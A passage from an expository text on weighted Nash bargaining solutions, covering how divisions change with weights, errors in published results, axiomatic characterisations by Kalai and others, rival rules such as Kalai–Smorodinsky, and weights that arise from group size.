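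These formulas apply only while 140w lies between 60 and 90, the utilities A has at the two ends of the edge. That means a weight between 60/140 ≈ 0.43 and 90/140 ≈ 0.64. On the first edge, the line would reach A's axis at 300, so A gets 300w until its utility reaches 60 at w = 0.2. On the last edge, the line reaches A's axis at 100, so A gets 100w from w = 0.9 onwards. In between, the outcome stays at a corner:

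| A's weight | Utilities of A and B | What happens to the items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | (300w, 100(1 − w)) | They share the field; B takes the rest |
| 0.2 to 0.43 | (60, 80) | A takes the field; B takes the rest |
| 0.43 to 0.64 | (140w, 140(1 − w)) | A takes the field, B takes the wine and they share the shares |
| 0.64 to 0.9 | (90, 50) | A takes the field and the shares; B takes the wine |
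| 0.9 to 1 | (100w, 500(1 − w)) | They share the wine; A takes the rest |

The division stays at one of the two corners for almost half of all possible weights. At (60, 80), A can gain 1 per cent, or 0.6, only by taking shares worth 0.6 to B, which lowers B's utility by 0.75 per cent. If A gives up 1 per cent, B receives a piece of the field worth only 0.2 to B, a gain of 0.25 per cent. So the division stays at this corner when the ratio of A's weight to B's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Raising A's weight from 0.25 to 0.40 therefore gains A nothing, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 gains A 21 units of utility.

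The thresholds also depend on the fallbacks. If A could get 20 without a deal and B still got nothing, A's gains at the two middle corners would be 40 and 70 instead of 60 and 90. The outcome would stay at (60, 80) for weights from 0.14 to 0.33 and at (90, 50) for weights from 0.58 to 0.875. With equal weights, A would get 80 and B would get 60. A's better fallback therefore moves the division in A's favour at some weights but makes no difference at others, such as w = 0.3 and w = 0.8.

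Vazirani uses this ordering of edges and corners to find the best division by binary search. Each edge and each corner has its own range of weights, and the ranges follow one another along the frontier. A computer can pick an edge near the middle, work out its range and check whether the actual weight lies within it. If the weight lies above or below the range, the computer discards everything on the wrong side and repeats the process with what remains. Each step removes about half of the remaining slopes, so the search takes few steps even when the frontier has a very large number of corners.

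### Linear welfare weights jump from corner to corner

Maximizing a plain weighted sum of utilities divides the same estate very differently. If A's utility has linear welfare weight λ and B's has 1 − λ, each item goes entirely to the heir for whom its weighted value is higher. A gets the field when 60λ exceeds 20(1 − λ), which means λ is above 0.25. A also gets the shares when λ is above 0.5 and the wine when λ is above about 0.83.

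| Weight on A | Weighted log rule | Plain weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (30, 90) | (0, 100) |
| 0.30 | (60, 80) | (60, 80) |
| 0.49 | (68.6, 71.4) | (60, 80) |
| 0.51 | (71.4, 68.6) | (90, 50) |
| 0.60 | (84, 56) | (90, 50) |
| 0.80 | (90, 50) | (90, 50) |
| 0.95 | (95, 25) | (100, 0) |

Raising A's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves 30 units of utility from B to A under the weighted sum, but 2.8 under the log rule. At 0.5, the weighted sum is 70 everywhere on the middle edge, so maximizing it doesn't single out any point there. Putting both heirs on a common scale first, as in the relative utilitarian solution that Peitler considers, would change nothing here because each heir already values the whole estate at 100.

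The essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* defends linear weights against this kind of example, mainly by arguing that the example leaves out diminishing returns. People usually care less about each further unit, so their frontier curves and a plain sum picks intermediate points. That is right for the quarter circle, where the division also moves smoothly with linear weights. But it doesn't help with an estate of shares and farmland, where the value of a modest amount of an asset may be almost exactly proportional to its size. The frontier then has nearly straight edges, and a small error in a linear weight can give a whole asset to the wrong heir.

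The essay also argues that anyone who prefers a compromise to a gamble between the extremes is adding an aversion to risk that the parties don't have. Like Peitler's objection to the coin flip, this argument counts more against a single decision-maker than against two heirs who must each consent to the deal.

### Jumps when the parties cannot use lotteries

Without lotteries, the agreement the log rule selects can also jump as the weights change. Suppose the only feasible agreements are (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10). Their scores are w log 10, log 4 and (1 − w) log 10. As w rises, the choice jumps from (1, 10) to (4, 4) at w = 1 − log 4/log 10 ≈ 0.398, and then to (10, 1) at w = log 4/log 10 ≈ 0.602.

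Party 1's utility rises at each switch, as the proof requires, but the jumps are large. Raising party 1's weight from 0.60 to 0.61 raises its utility from 4 to 10. V(w) is made of three straight pieces here, and its slope changes abruptly at both switches. At each switching weight, two agreements tie. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines the weighted Nash solution as the set of all maximisers, so at w ≈ 0.602 the solution contains both (10, 1) and (4, 4).

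No linear welfare weights would select (4, 4) in this example. A coin flip between the other two agreements gives each party 5.5 on average, so whatever the weights, at least one of those agreements has a weighted sum of 5.5 or more, compared with 4 for (4, 4). *Total utilitarianism is fine* makes the general point that a point in a dip of the frontier maximises no linear sum. The log rule can select some points in a dip, but not all. If the compromise were (3, 3), the log rule would never choose it, because its weighted product would always be 3. At equal weights both extremes have a weighted product of √10 ≈ 3.16, and at any other weights one of them has a higher product than that.

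If the parties can use lotteries, the frontier becomes the straight line from (10, 1) to (1, 10), and the jumps disappear. Equal weights give (5.5, 5.5), which both parties prefer to (4, 4). For weights between 1/11 and 10/11, party 1 gets an expected utility of 11w and party 2 gets 11(1 − w). At w = 0.6, the parties draw lots that give party 1 its preferred agreement with probability 0.62, and their expected utilities are 6.6 and 4.4. Outside that range of weights, the party with the larger weight gets its preferred agreement for certain.

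A dip in the frontier doesn't always make the chosen division jump as the weights change. Of Qin and colleagues' two inward-bowing frontiers, the one made of two straight segments has a jump at the weight where two points tie, but the one for the two firms has none. The two firms' frontier has a single best division for every pair of weights. The argument that rules out jumps for convex sets uses convexity only to guarantee a single best division, so it applies here too.

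### Two published exceptions that are errors

Gerchak's general result, that a party with more weight gets more when the frontier bows outward, is correct. He also gives an example with an inward-bowing frontier, in which two parties get amounts A and B of a resource, with AB = K and each amount at least 1. He concludes that more bargaining power usually lowers a party's share in this example, because its share falls as its weight rises above about 0.21.

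The proof at the start of this section rules that out, since it holds for a feasible set of any shape. A numerical check agrees. Take K = 4 and fallbacks of 1 for both parties. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a quadratic equation for party 1's amount with a single positive solution:

| Party 1's weight | Party 1's amount | Party 2's amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 3.30 |
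| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.30 | 1.21 |

Gerchak's formula for party 1's amount is right and gives these numbers, but he makes a sign error when he differentiates it with respect to the weight. One term under the square root is positive in the formula but negative in his derivative. At a weight of 0.5, his derivative requires the square root of a negative number. The correct derivative always has the same sign as party 1's gain, its amount minus its fallback. That gain is positive, so the amount rises with the weight.

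His general formula for the rate of change also leads to the right answer. Its numerator, u2 + s u1 in the notation above, is always positive. Although c is negative on an inward-bowing frontier, the denominator cannot be negative at a smooth maximum of the objective, since that would make the point a local minimum. The inward bow does allow the division to change faster. When party 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the ratio of the weights goes from 1 to 4, while the ratio of the gains goes from 1 to about 11. A convex set would have limited the ratio of the gains to 4. With lotteries, party 1's average amounts at the three weights would be 1.6, 2.5 and 3.4.

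Gerchak's other surprising result concerns several parties who divide a fixed amount K of a resource. He finds that each party's share falls as K grows, and writes, "We cannot explain this implication." The result comes from an extra exponent that he leaves in the optimality condition. The correct condition says that the gains of any two parties are in the same ratio as their weights. Let party i have weight αi and fallback xi, with weights that add up to 1. The gains add up to K minus the sum of all the fallbacks, so party i receives

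xi + αi (K − Σxj).

Each party's share therefore grows with the total K at a rate equal to its weight. If three parties have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fallbacks of 10, 0 and 0, they get 55, 27 and 18 from a total of 100, and 105, 57 and 38 from a total of 200. Gerchak's correctly derived formula for two parties is a special case of this one and also rises with K.

When items are indivisible, a party can end up worse off because there is more to divide. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which an extra item lowers one party's utility from 5 to 4 under the rule with equal weights. This can't happen when the parties share a single divisible resource and value it linearly, as in Gerchak's model.

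### Weights close to zero and one

On a convex set, party 1 gets at least the fraction w of its maximum feasible utility. This follows from the proportional-fairness inequality in the form w u1/v1 + (1 − w) u2/v2 ≤ 1, where (v1, v2) is the best division. At the point where u1 reaches its maximum, M1, the second term isn't negative, so w M1/v1 is at most 1 and v1 is at least w M1. As w approaches 1, party 1's utility therefore approaches its maximum, and party 2's approaches the most it can have while party 1 gets that maximum.

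That leftover can be zero, as in the estate, where A has to hold every item to reach 100. It can also be substantial, as on the disc described earlier, where party 2's utility approaches 1 even as its weight approaches zero. How quickly the weaker party's utility falls also varies. A would get 3 units from the estate if its weight were 0.01, while B would get 5 at the same weight. An heir with almost no weight first receives the item with the lowest ratio of the other heir's valuation to its own.

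If the feasible set is a finite list of agreements, a weight close to 1 for party 1 selects its favourite among the agreements that leave party 2 with some gain. If the list of three agreements also contained (20, 0), the log rule would never choose it while party 2 had any positive weight, because the logarithm of party 2's gain would be minus infinity. As party 1's weight approached 1, its utility would therefore approach 10 instead of 20. With lotteries it could approach 20, since the parties could agree to (20, 0) with a probability close to 1 and to another agreement otherwise.

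At a weight of exactly 0, the rule may not pick a single division. Suppose the estate also includes some family papers that A values at 10 and B values at nothing. With w = 0, only B's utility counts, and B gets its maximum of 100 whether A receives the papers or the heirs throw them away. With any positive w, A gets the papers. The outcome stays at (10, 100) until w reaches 10/310 ≈ 0.03, when A starts to receive part of the field. With two parties, a natural way to settle these ties is to take the limit of the divisions as the weight approaches 0. This limit always exists, because each party's utility moves in only one direction as the weight changes, and it wastes nothing.

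### What changes with three parties

With three or more parties, a party's own utility still never falls when its weight rises, and on a convex set the utilities still change continuously. However, a rise in one party's weight can also benefit another party, which is impossible with two parties because a gain for one along the frontier is always a loss for the other.

Three data flows share a network of two links, each with a capacity of 1. Flow A uses both links, B uses only the first and C uses only the second. If all three weights are 1, A gets a rate of 1/3, and B and C each get 2/3. If B's weight doubles, A's rate falls to 1/4 and B's rises to 3/4. C's rate also rises to 3/4, because A now uses less of C's link as well. C's rate therefore rises even though its share of the total weight falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

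Chakrabarty and Devanur, in *On Competitiveness in Uniform Utility Allocation Markets*, study when this can happen. They treat the weights as sums of money and call a market competitive if giving one buyer more money never raises another buyer's utility. They prove that when the only constraints are caps on the total utility of each group of buyers, as in the two-link network, the market is competitive only if the caps are submodular. This means that the amount a new member adds to a group's highest possible total never grows as the group gets larger. Kamal Jain and Vazirani had already proved the converse, that submodular caps make the market competitive.

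The network fails this test. Adding C to A leaves the maximum total at 1, but adding C to A and B raises it from 1 to 2. The caps are therefore not submodular, so by Chakrabarty and Devanur's theorem, some increase in one flow's weight helps another flow, as doubling B's weight does.

Vazirani shows that when two parties face only linear constraints with rational data, the best division is also rational. With three parties, it can be irrational. For example, if the second link in the network has a capacity of 2 and the weights are equal, A's rate is 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.423.

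The most serious change concerns weights of zero, because the division that the parties approach as their weights shrink to zero can depend on how fast each weight shrinks. Suppose C can collect 100 dollars of its own, while A and B have to share a separate 100 dollars. Each values money linearly, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. C always gets its full 100 dollars, and A and B split the rest in proportion to their weights. If A's and B's weights stay equal as they shrink, each gets 50 dollars. If B's weight shrinks faster, A can get nearly everything. Weights of 0.01 for A and 0.0001 for B give A about 99 dollars, and weights of 0.001 and 0.000001 give A about 99.90 dollars.

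Both sequences of weights approach the same limit, in which A and B have weight 0 and C has weight 1. But A's payment stays at 50 dollars in one sequence and approaches 100 in the other, so no choice of division at the limit can make the rule continuous there. This problem doesn't arise with two parties, because when one weight is 0 the other must be 1, and the weights can approach that point along only one path.

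One remedy is to give every party a small minimum weight, for example by scaling all the weights down by 1 per cent and dividing the freed 1 per cent equally among the parties. A and B then each have a weight of at least 0.0033, and the best division is unique for any original weights and changes continuously with them, even where some are zero. In the example, A and B would get 50 dollars each when their original weights are zero, because their minimum weights are equal. If A's minimum were twice B's, A would get two thirds of the money. Whoever sets the minimum weights therefore decides how parties with no weight of their own share what the others leave.

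## When the result is a Nash bargaining solution

Many rules could divide the gains from an agreement. Nash derived the equal-weight log rule from four conditions, which economists call axioms. They apply to a rule as a whole, which assigns one feasible point to every bargaining problem, so an axiom can connect the choice in one problem with the choice in another. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), Nash's four axioms are:

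- Pareto optimality: the rule never selects a point when another feasible point is better for both parties.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive constant multiplies that party's utility at the selected point by the same constant and changes nothing else.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties' utilities leaves the feasible set unchanged, the rule gives both parties the same utility.
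- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the selected point remains feasible, the rule still selects it.

Only the rule that maximises the product of the gains satisfies all four axioms, so w must be 0.5. Nash described symmetry as an expression of equal bargaining skill. It is the only axiom that requires equal treatment, so dropping it should allow rules with unequal weights. Kalai showed that dropping it allows almost no other new rules.

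### Kalai's result for two parties

Any rule that satisfies the other three axioms selects a point from the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ 1, where neither utility is negative. By Pareto optimality, this point lies on the line u1 + u2 = 1, so it is (w, 1 − w) for some w. If w and 1 − w are both positive, the rule must also select the weighted Nash point with these weights from every other convex set.

To see why, take another convex set in which no point leaves either party below its fallback, and let (v1, v2) be its weighted Nash point. Multiply party 1's utilities by w/v1 and party 2's by (1 − w)/v2, which moves the weighted Nash point to (w, 1 − w). Every feasible point satisfies w u1/v1 + (1 − w) u2/v2 ≤ 1 in the original units, which becomes u1 + u2 ≤ 1 in the new units. The rescaled set therefore lies inside the triangle and contains (w, 1 − w), the point the rule selects from the triangle. By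 independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule also selects this point from the rescaled set. By scale invariance, it therefore selects (v1, v2) in the original units.

On the quarter circle with w = 0.36, for example, the weighted Nash point is (0.6, 0.8). The multipliers are 0.6 for u1 and 0.8 for u2, and applying them turns the quarter circle into an arc of an ellipse that touches the line u1 + u2 = 1 at (0.36, 0.64) and lies below it everywhere else.

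Nash's proof works the same way. He rescales so that the best point becomes (1, 1) and encloses the set in a large square with one side on the line u1 + u2 = 2. He needs symmetry only to conclude that the choice from this square is (1, 1).

One choice from the simplest bargaining problem thus determines the choices in all the others. Any single bargain on the frontier fits some pair of weights, but Kalai's theorem requires the same pair in every problem. Anbarci and Sun therefore understate characterisations like Kalai's when they remark that these amount to describing every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, described below, meets both conditions, yet no fixed w reproduces its choices. Kalai also obtained the weighted solutions by replicating the parties of a symmetric bargain.

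The proof did not cover rules that select (1, 0) or (0, 1) from the triangle. A rule that always gives party 1 its maximum, then gives party 2 as much as possible, satisfies the same three axioms. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) includes such dictatorial rules by allowing weights of zero. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) excludes them by replacing Pareto optimality with the requirement that both parties gain something, and proves that efficiency then follows from scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

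Suppose a rule wasted part of the surplus and selected (0.3, 0.3) from the triangle. If the triangle is shrunk to 60 per cent of its size, the smaller triangle lies inside the original and still contains (0.3, 0.3), so the rule must select that point again. But scale invariance requires it to select 60 per cent of its original choice, which is (0.18, 0.18), and no rule can select both. The argument fails for a rule that always selects (0, 0), because scaling leaves that point unchanged, which is why Roth requires a gain for both parties. *A characterization of the asymmetric Nash solution* (2015) shows that a still weaker condition is enough.

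### Weights from a ranking of logarithms

Kalai's proof needs a convex set because it relies on a line with the whole set on one side. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura describe a way to derive the same weights that also works for non-convex sets, where a rule may select several tied points. They start from Kenneth Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that when options are removed and some of the selected points remain, the rule selects exactly those selected points that remain. Together with efficiency and continuity, this implies that the rule always selects the highest-ranked feasible utility pairs under a single ranking.

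We now take the logarithm of each utility. Multiplying party 1's utilities by 3 adds log 3 to each of their logarithms. Under scale invariance, this cannot change which of two pairs ranks higher, and the same is true for any positive factor and for party 2. The ranking therefore depends only on the differences between the two pairs' logarithms, which give the factor by which each party's utility changes from one pair to the other.

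Suppose that doubling party 1's utility exactly makes up for dividing party 2's by 2.83. Making the same trade twice must also be neutral, so quadrupling party 1's utility makes up for dividing party 2's by 8. Half the trade must be neutral too, and by continuity so must every other multiple of it. In a plot of the changes in the two logarithms, the neutral changes form a straight line through the origin, and the improvements fill the half-plane on one side. The weight vector is perpendicular to this line. Since 0.6 log 2 equals 0.4 log 2.83, party 1's weight is w = 0.6. With more parties, the half-plane becomes a half-space, whose existence follows from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti.

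### Coarse solutions for unsettled weights

This argument assumes that the ranking is complete, so that for any two divisions, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Nakada and Nakamura doubt that this always holds, particularly when people disagree about the parties' bargaining power or about how to trade equality against the total. In their example, nobody can rank an equal but poor outcome against an unequal one with a high total, so both are acceptable. Then a third outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but has a lower total than the unequal one. It seems sensible to keep the unequal outcome, accept the new one and drop the equal one. This violates Arrow's axiom, which requires that if any of the originally selected outcomes is still selected, all of them must be.

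Nakada and Nakamura replace Arrow's axiom with two weaker conditions. First, if a point is feasible in two problems, the rule must select it in both exactly when it selects it from the two combined. Second, if a feasible set grows but the rule selects none of the new points, it must still select every point it selected before. The rules that meet these conditions, along with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, are the coarse Nash solutions.

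A coarse solution replaces the half-plane of improvements with an open set that can be smaller. This set must include every change that raises both parties' utilities and exclude every change that raises neither. It must also include the sum of any two of its changes, so that two improvements in a row count as an improvement. The solution consists of all feasible points from which no feasible change is an improvement.

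In one useful case, a change is an improvement only if it raises the weighted log objective for every weight in some range. If Ruth and Omar agree only that Ruth's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the coarse solution for their 100 dollars is every full split that gives Ruth between 40 and 60 dollars. Without lotteries, the coarse solution can also include a compromise that no pair of weights would select. If the only agreements are (10, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 10), the log rule doesn't select (3, 3) at any weights. But if party 1's weight can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, (3, 3) stays in the coarse solution because neither of the other agreements beats it at every weight in that range.

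Accepting every change that is an improvement for at least one weight in the range can leave both parties worse off. For example, doubling party 1's utility while cutting party 2's to 40 per cent is an improvement at w = 0.6, and the mirror-image change is an improvement at w = 0.4. Making both changes leaves each party with 80 per cent of its original utility.

Another coarse solution ignores small differences in the product of gains. With equal weights and a threshold of 5 per cent, it contains every split that gives Ruth between about 39.1 and 60.9 dollars. Nakada and Nakamura's formula for this example compares the difference between two products with the threshold, but their own definition applies the threshold to the logarithm of the products' ratio. Applying a fixed threshold to the difference would also violate scale invariance.

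Each coarse solution includes, for every feasible set, the choices of one particular weighted Nash solution. The proof uses the rule about sums. If no line through the origin had all the improvements on one side, some combination of improvements would add up to a change that raises neither party's utility, which the definition rules out. So there is such a line, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the weights. Weighted Nash solutions therefore narrow the choice more than any others in the family, and parties who use a coarser one still need some other way to choose within the range it leaves them.

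### A random dictator with fixed odds

Kalai's axioms allow any w, while Anbarci and Sun have an axiom, weighted midpoint domination, that singles out one. It requires each party to do at least as well as it would on average in a lottery for the right to dictate the outcome. Party 1 wins the lottery with probability w, and the winner takes its maximum and leaves the other with its fallback. In the estate of a field, shares and wine, each heir values the whole at 100, so with w = 0.6 the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. The log rule gives them 84 and 56.

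This axiom and independence of irrelevant alternatives are enough to determine the rule, without scale invariance or Pareto optimality. If a convex set has weighted Nash point (v1, v2), the tangent there meets the axes at v1/w for party 1 and v2/(1 − w) for party 2. In the triangle under this line, the lottery is worth w × v1/w = v1 to party 1 and, similarly, v2 to party 2. No other point in the triangle is at least as good for both, so the rule must select (v1, v2) from the triangle. The original set lies inside the triangle and contains (v1, v2), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule selects that point from the original set too. The economist Hervé Moulin proved the equal-weights case in 1983.

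The lottery gives the weight a concrete meaning as the odds of dictating, but it assumes that the dictator leaves the other party nothing, even things the dictator doesn't want. Suppose the estate again includes the family papers, worth 10 to A and nothing to B. If B dictated, it would lose nothing by leaving them to A. With w = 0.01, a lottery in which each dictator left the other whatever it didn't want would be worth 11 to A on average, while the log rule gives A only the papers, worth 10. So the axiom guarantees each party its share of what it could take for itself, but doesn't guarantee that the log rule beats every lottery with the same odds.

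### When proportional fairness qualifies

Weighted proportional fairness is a bargaining solution only if its logarithms apply to gains in utility. Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, notes that the unweighted version is the only bandwidth allocation rule that satisfies Nash's four axioms if each user's utility is linear in their rate. For two users, Kalai's argument extends this to unequal weights. The rate each user gets without an agreement must also be zero, or the rule must apply to rates above it, as in Yaïche and colleagues' model with guaranteed minimum rates.

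Linear utility is sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary. A user's elasticity is the percentage by which its utility gain rises when its rate rises by one per cent. The bargaining solution weights percentage changes in gains, so in terms of rates it multiplies each user's weight by that user's elasticity, while proportional fairness on raw rates leaves the weights unchanged. The two rules therefore agree at a given pair of rates only if both users have the same elasticity there. Different networks can lead to any pair of rates, so the rules agree in every network only if both elasticities equal the same constant k at all rates. Each user's gain is then a constant times its rate to the power k. Linear utilities have k = 1, and two square-root utilities have k = 0.5. If the powers differ, the bargaining solution is still proportionally fair, but with each user's weight multiplied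 by its power.

Proportional fairness on rates no longer gives the Nash bargaining solution when a user needs only a limited rate or has a fallback. Suppose a file transfer and a voice call share a link with 100 units of capacity and have equal weights. The transfer's utility is linear in its rate, while the call's rises in proportion to its rate up to 10 units and then stays flat. Proportional fairness on rates gives each of them 50 units, though the call can't use 40 of its units. The bargaining solution gives the call 10 units and the transfer 90. If both flows are file transfers but one could get 20 units from a backup line without an agreement, the bargaining solution gives that one 60 units and the other 40, while proportional fairness on rates still gives each 50.

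Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, draw a similar distinction for costs. They classify fairness rules by the comparisons between parties they require. The Nash product, applied to each party's improvement over a benchmark, requires none. The α-fair rules, applied to raw costs, require a common unit and a common zero. In the logarithmic case, the choice of unit doesn't affect the result, as with gains, but the choice of zero still does.

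### When the options shrink

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most criticism of the four axioms. If we remove every point that gives party 2 more than 0.5 from the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ 1, the equal-weight Nash point stays at (0.5, 0.5), even though the most party 2 can get is now half the most party 1 can get. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that the axiom keeps solutions from reflecting such shifts in bargaining power. The economist William Thomson, whom Nakada and Nakamura quote, asks why the compromise should not move against a party when the set of options shrinks in a way that is skewed against that party.

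Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule whose selected point does move. It selects the last feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, which gives each party its own maximum and is usually not feasible. After the cut, the ideal point is (1, 0.5), so party 1 must get twice as much as party 2, and the rule selects (2/3, 1/3).

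Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies individual monotonicity instead of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Individual monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows and neither party's maximum changes, neither party ends up with less. Nash's rule violates this condition. In the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), it selects (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the set grows so that its corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). Party 2 can then get more than before at every level of party 1's utility between 0 and 1, yet Nash's rule selects (1, 0.7), which leaves party 2 worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both parties about 0.77 in the larger set.

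Nash defends his axiom by arguing that two people who would agree on a point when all points are available should also be willing to promise in advance not to consider some of the others. That is convincing when an arbitrator proposes the division, the setting in which Vartiainen finds the axiom most appropriate. It is less convincing when each party argues from what it could have had, because a removed option may have supported one side's demands. Someone who thinks the cut shifted bargaining power can still describe the new outcome with the weighted rule by raising party 1's weight from 0.5 to 2/3. But then the weight depends on the feasible set, and Kalai's theorem no longer restricts which outcomes the rule can select.

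Terje Lensberg and Thomson later derived the equal-weight solution without this axiom, in an argument that Vartiainen sets out. They consider groups of any size and require bilateral stability, which means that if all but two parties leave with their agreed shares, the rule must give the remaining two the same division as before. Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies this requirement along with Pareto optimality, equal treatment, continuity and scale invariance.

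The network of two links shows the difference. With equal weights, Nash's rule gives 1/3 to flow A, which uses both links, and 2/3 each to B and C, which use one link each. If C leaves and keeps its 2/3, A and B have a capacity of 1 to share on B's link, but A can get at most 1/3 because only 1/3 remains on C's link. Nash's rule again gives A 1/3 and B 2/3.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives all three flows 1/2. If C leaves with its half, A can get at most 1/2 while B can get up to 1, which is the cut triangle again with the parties swapped. The rule now gives A 1/3 and B 2/3, so A would lose a third of its agreed share because C left. This makes the rule awkward for agreements that people carry out in stages, though it doesn't refute the rule, since a party's prospects do change when others leave.

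### How much each party cares

Scale invariance prevents anyone from gaining by using bigger numbers for their utility, but it also removes any information about how much each party has at stake. *The geometric importance of side payments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which Alice and Bob must split 100 tokens. Each token is worth $0.01 to Alice and $10,000,000 to Bob. With equal weights, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the same split.

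The essay's answer is that the feasible set omits payments between Alice and Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, he can take all the tokens, exchange them for $1 billion and give her $500 million. He ends up with as much as before, and she gets a billion times more. Once payments are possible, the frontier is a straight line in dollars, and equal weights select the largest total, split equally.

Nash made the same observation about money in 1950. In his barter example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 without money. With money, and if a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each of them, they would choose the trade with the highest total gain, which gives Bill 14 and Jack 4, and Bill would pay Jack 5 so that each gained 9. Unlike Bob, Bill is worse off when payments are possible. Nash's rule gives 12 and 5 under barter because Bill can pass on little of his gain by trading goods, and money removes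 that obstacle.

Payments settle who should hold the tokens, but not how to divide the money. One commenter on the essay objected that an equal split gives no value to Bob's better exchange rate. The essay's author replied that Bob's rate was a matter of luck, and that if he had paid to acquire it, he should recover his costs before the split. Another commenter argued that a purely rational Alice should expect no more than $1.00, the most she could get from any split without payments. The author answered that the billion dollars requires her consent as much as Bob's. This is a disagreement about the weights. Someone who thinks Bob's rate entitles him to more could give Alice a weight of 0.1, and she would get $100 million.

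For payments to restore the comparison, both parties must also value money linearly and have enough of it to make the payments. Few people would value their five hundredth million as much as their first, and Nash claimed only that linearity is often a good approximation over the range of amounts at stake.

When payments are impossible, a rule that drops scale invariance can reward a party for exaggerating its costs. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two electric vehicles with identical needs share a limited charging capacity. One conventional rule charges both the same implicit price for capacity, and each vehicle gets half. If one vehicle's cost is three times as large, whether from real urgency or from exaggeration, this rule gives it about 66 per cent. The allocation that maximizes the Nash product of improvements stays the same. Hall and colleagues conclude that a planner who uses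 the equal-price rule must have a way to measure costs accurately and prevent misreporting. A planner without one is safer using a rule that ignores intensity.

### Weighted versions of the rival rules

Alternatives to Nash's rule have weighted versions too. *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Dubra, 2003) drops symmetry and adds a restricted form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) describes this restricted form as applying only to cuts that preserve the ratio between the two parties' maximum utilities. The cut to u2 ≤ 0.5 changes that ratio, so Dubra's rule can select a different bargain after the cut.

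His axioms imply that, once both maxima are scaled to 1, the rule selects the point where the frontier meets the ray from the origin through (w, 1 − w), where (w, 1 − w) is the point it selects from the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ 1. To prove this, let the frontier point be (tw, t(1 − w)). By scale invariance, the rule selects this point from the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ t. The smaller set with corners at the origin, (1, 0), (0, 1) and this point lies inside that triangle and its maxima are in the same ratio, so by the restricted axiom the rule selects the same point from it. The original set contains the smaller set and has the same maxima, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than it does at that point. Since the point is on the frontier, the rule selects it.

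Each party's gain, as a fraction of its maximum, is therefore proportional to its weight, unless one party reaches its maximum along the ray. The other then takes whatever remains. Unlike the log rule, Dubra's rule doesn't stay at the corners of the estate's frontier. With a weight of 0.25 for heir A, Dubra's rule gives A 30 and B 90, whereas the log rule gives them 60 and 80.

Peitler's weighted relative utilitarian rule puts the parties on a common scale by dividing each one's utility by its maximum. His central axiom, which Nash's rule violates, is that allowing lotteries must never remove a point that the rule selected without them. Dropping symmetry from Nash's axioms is enough to get the weighted Nash rule, but dropping it from Peitler's also admits a rule that breaks every tie in party 1's favour and some rules with no fixed rate of exchange between the parties. Peitler therefore adds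 a continuity axiom and an independence axiom like the one in expected utility theory.

With w = 0.6, the three rules respond to the same cut in different ways:

| Rule | Choice from u1 + u2 ≤ 1 | Choice after the cut to u2 ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Dubra's weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Peitler's weighted relative utilitarian | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

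When party 2's options shrink, Dubra's rule shifts the outcome against it, while Peitler's rule shifts the outcome strongly in its favour. Peitler's rule measures each party's utility relative to the most that party can get. The cut lowers party 2's maximum to 0.5, so each unit of its utility counts for twice as much as before. Party 2 would therefore gain by destroying its own best options. Peitler defends the rescaling by arguing that only a party's position relative to its best possible outcome is comparable between people.

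He also notes that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one party in over 94.5 per cent of its cases, which resembles his rule's tendency to produce extreme outcomes. But many arbitration disputes are about whether one party owes the other anything, and an arbitrator who answers that question is not dividing a surplus.

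## Weights that arise from patience, proposal rights and numbers

Kalai's axioms do not determine w, so it has to come from something else. In 1953 Nash suggested that theorists should also model the negotiation, by writing down who can make which move and working out what two rational people would do. If the outcome agrees with a solution derived from axioms, each approach supports the other. Economists call this combined approach the Nash program. When the outcome is a weighted Nash solution, one can calculate the weights from features of the negotiation.

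### Numbers

Kalai needed only headcounts to produce unequal weights. Suppose that party 1 is really p people with identical interests and party 2 is q people with identical interests. All p + q of them bargain on equal terms, so they choose the agreement with the highest product of everyone's gains. If people on the same side get the same utility, that product is u1^p × u2^q. Scaled to add up to 1, the exponents give

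w = p/(p + q).

A group of three people bargaining with a group of two has a weight of 0.6. If the five divide 100 dollars and value money linearly, each gets 20 dollars, so the larger group gets 60. Kalai proved that replicating a symmetric bargain in this way gives exactly the nonsymmetric Nash solutions. A weight that is not a ratio of whole numbers can be approximated as closely as desired by using larger groups.

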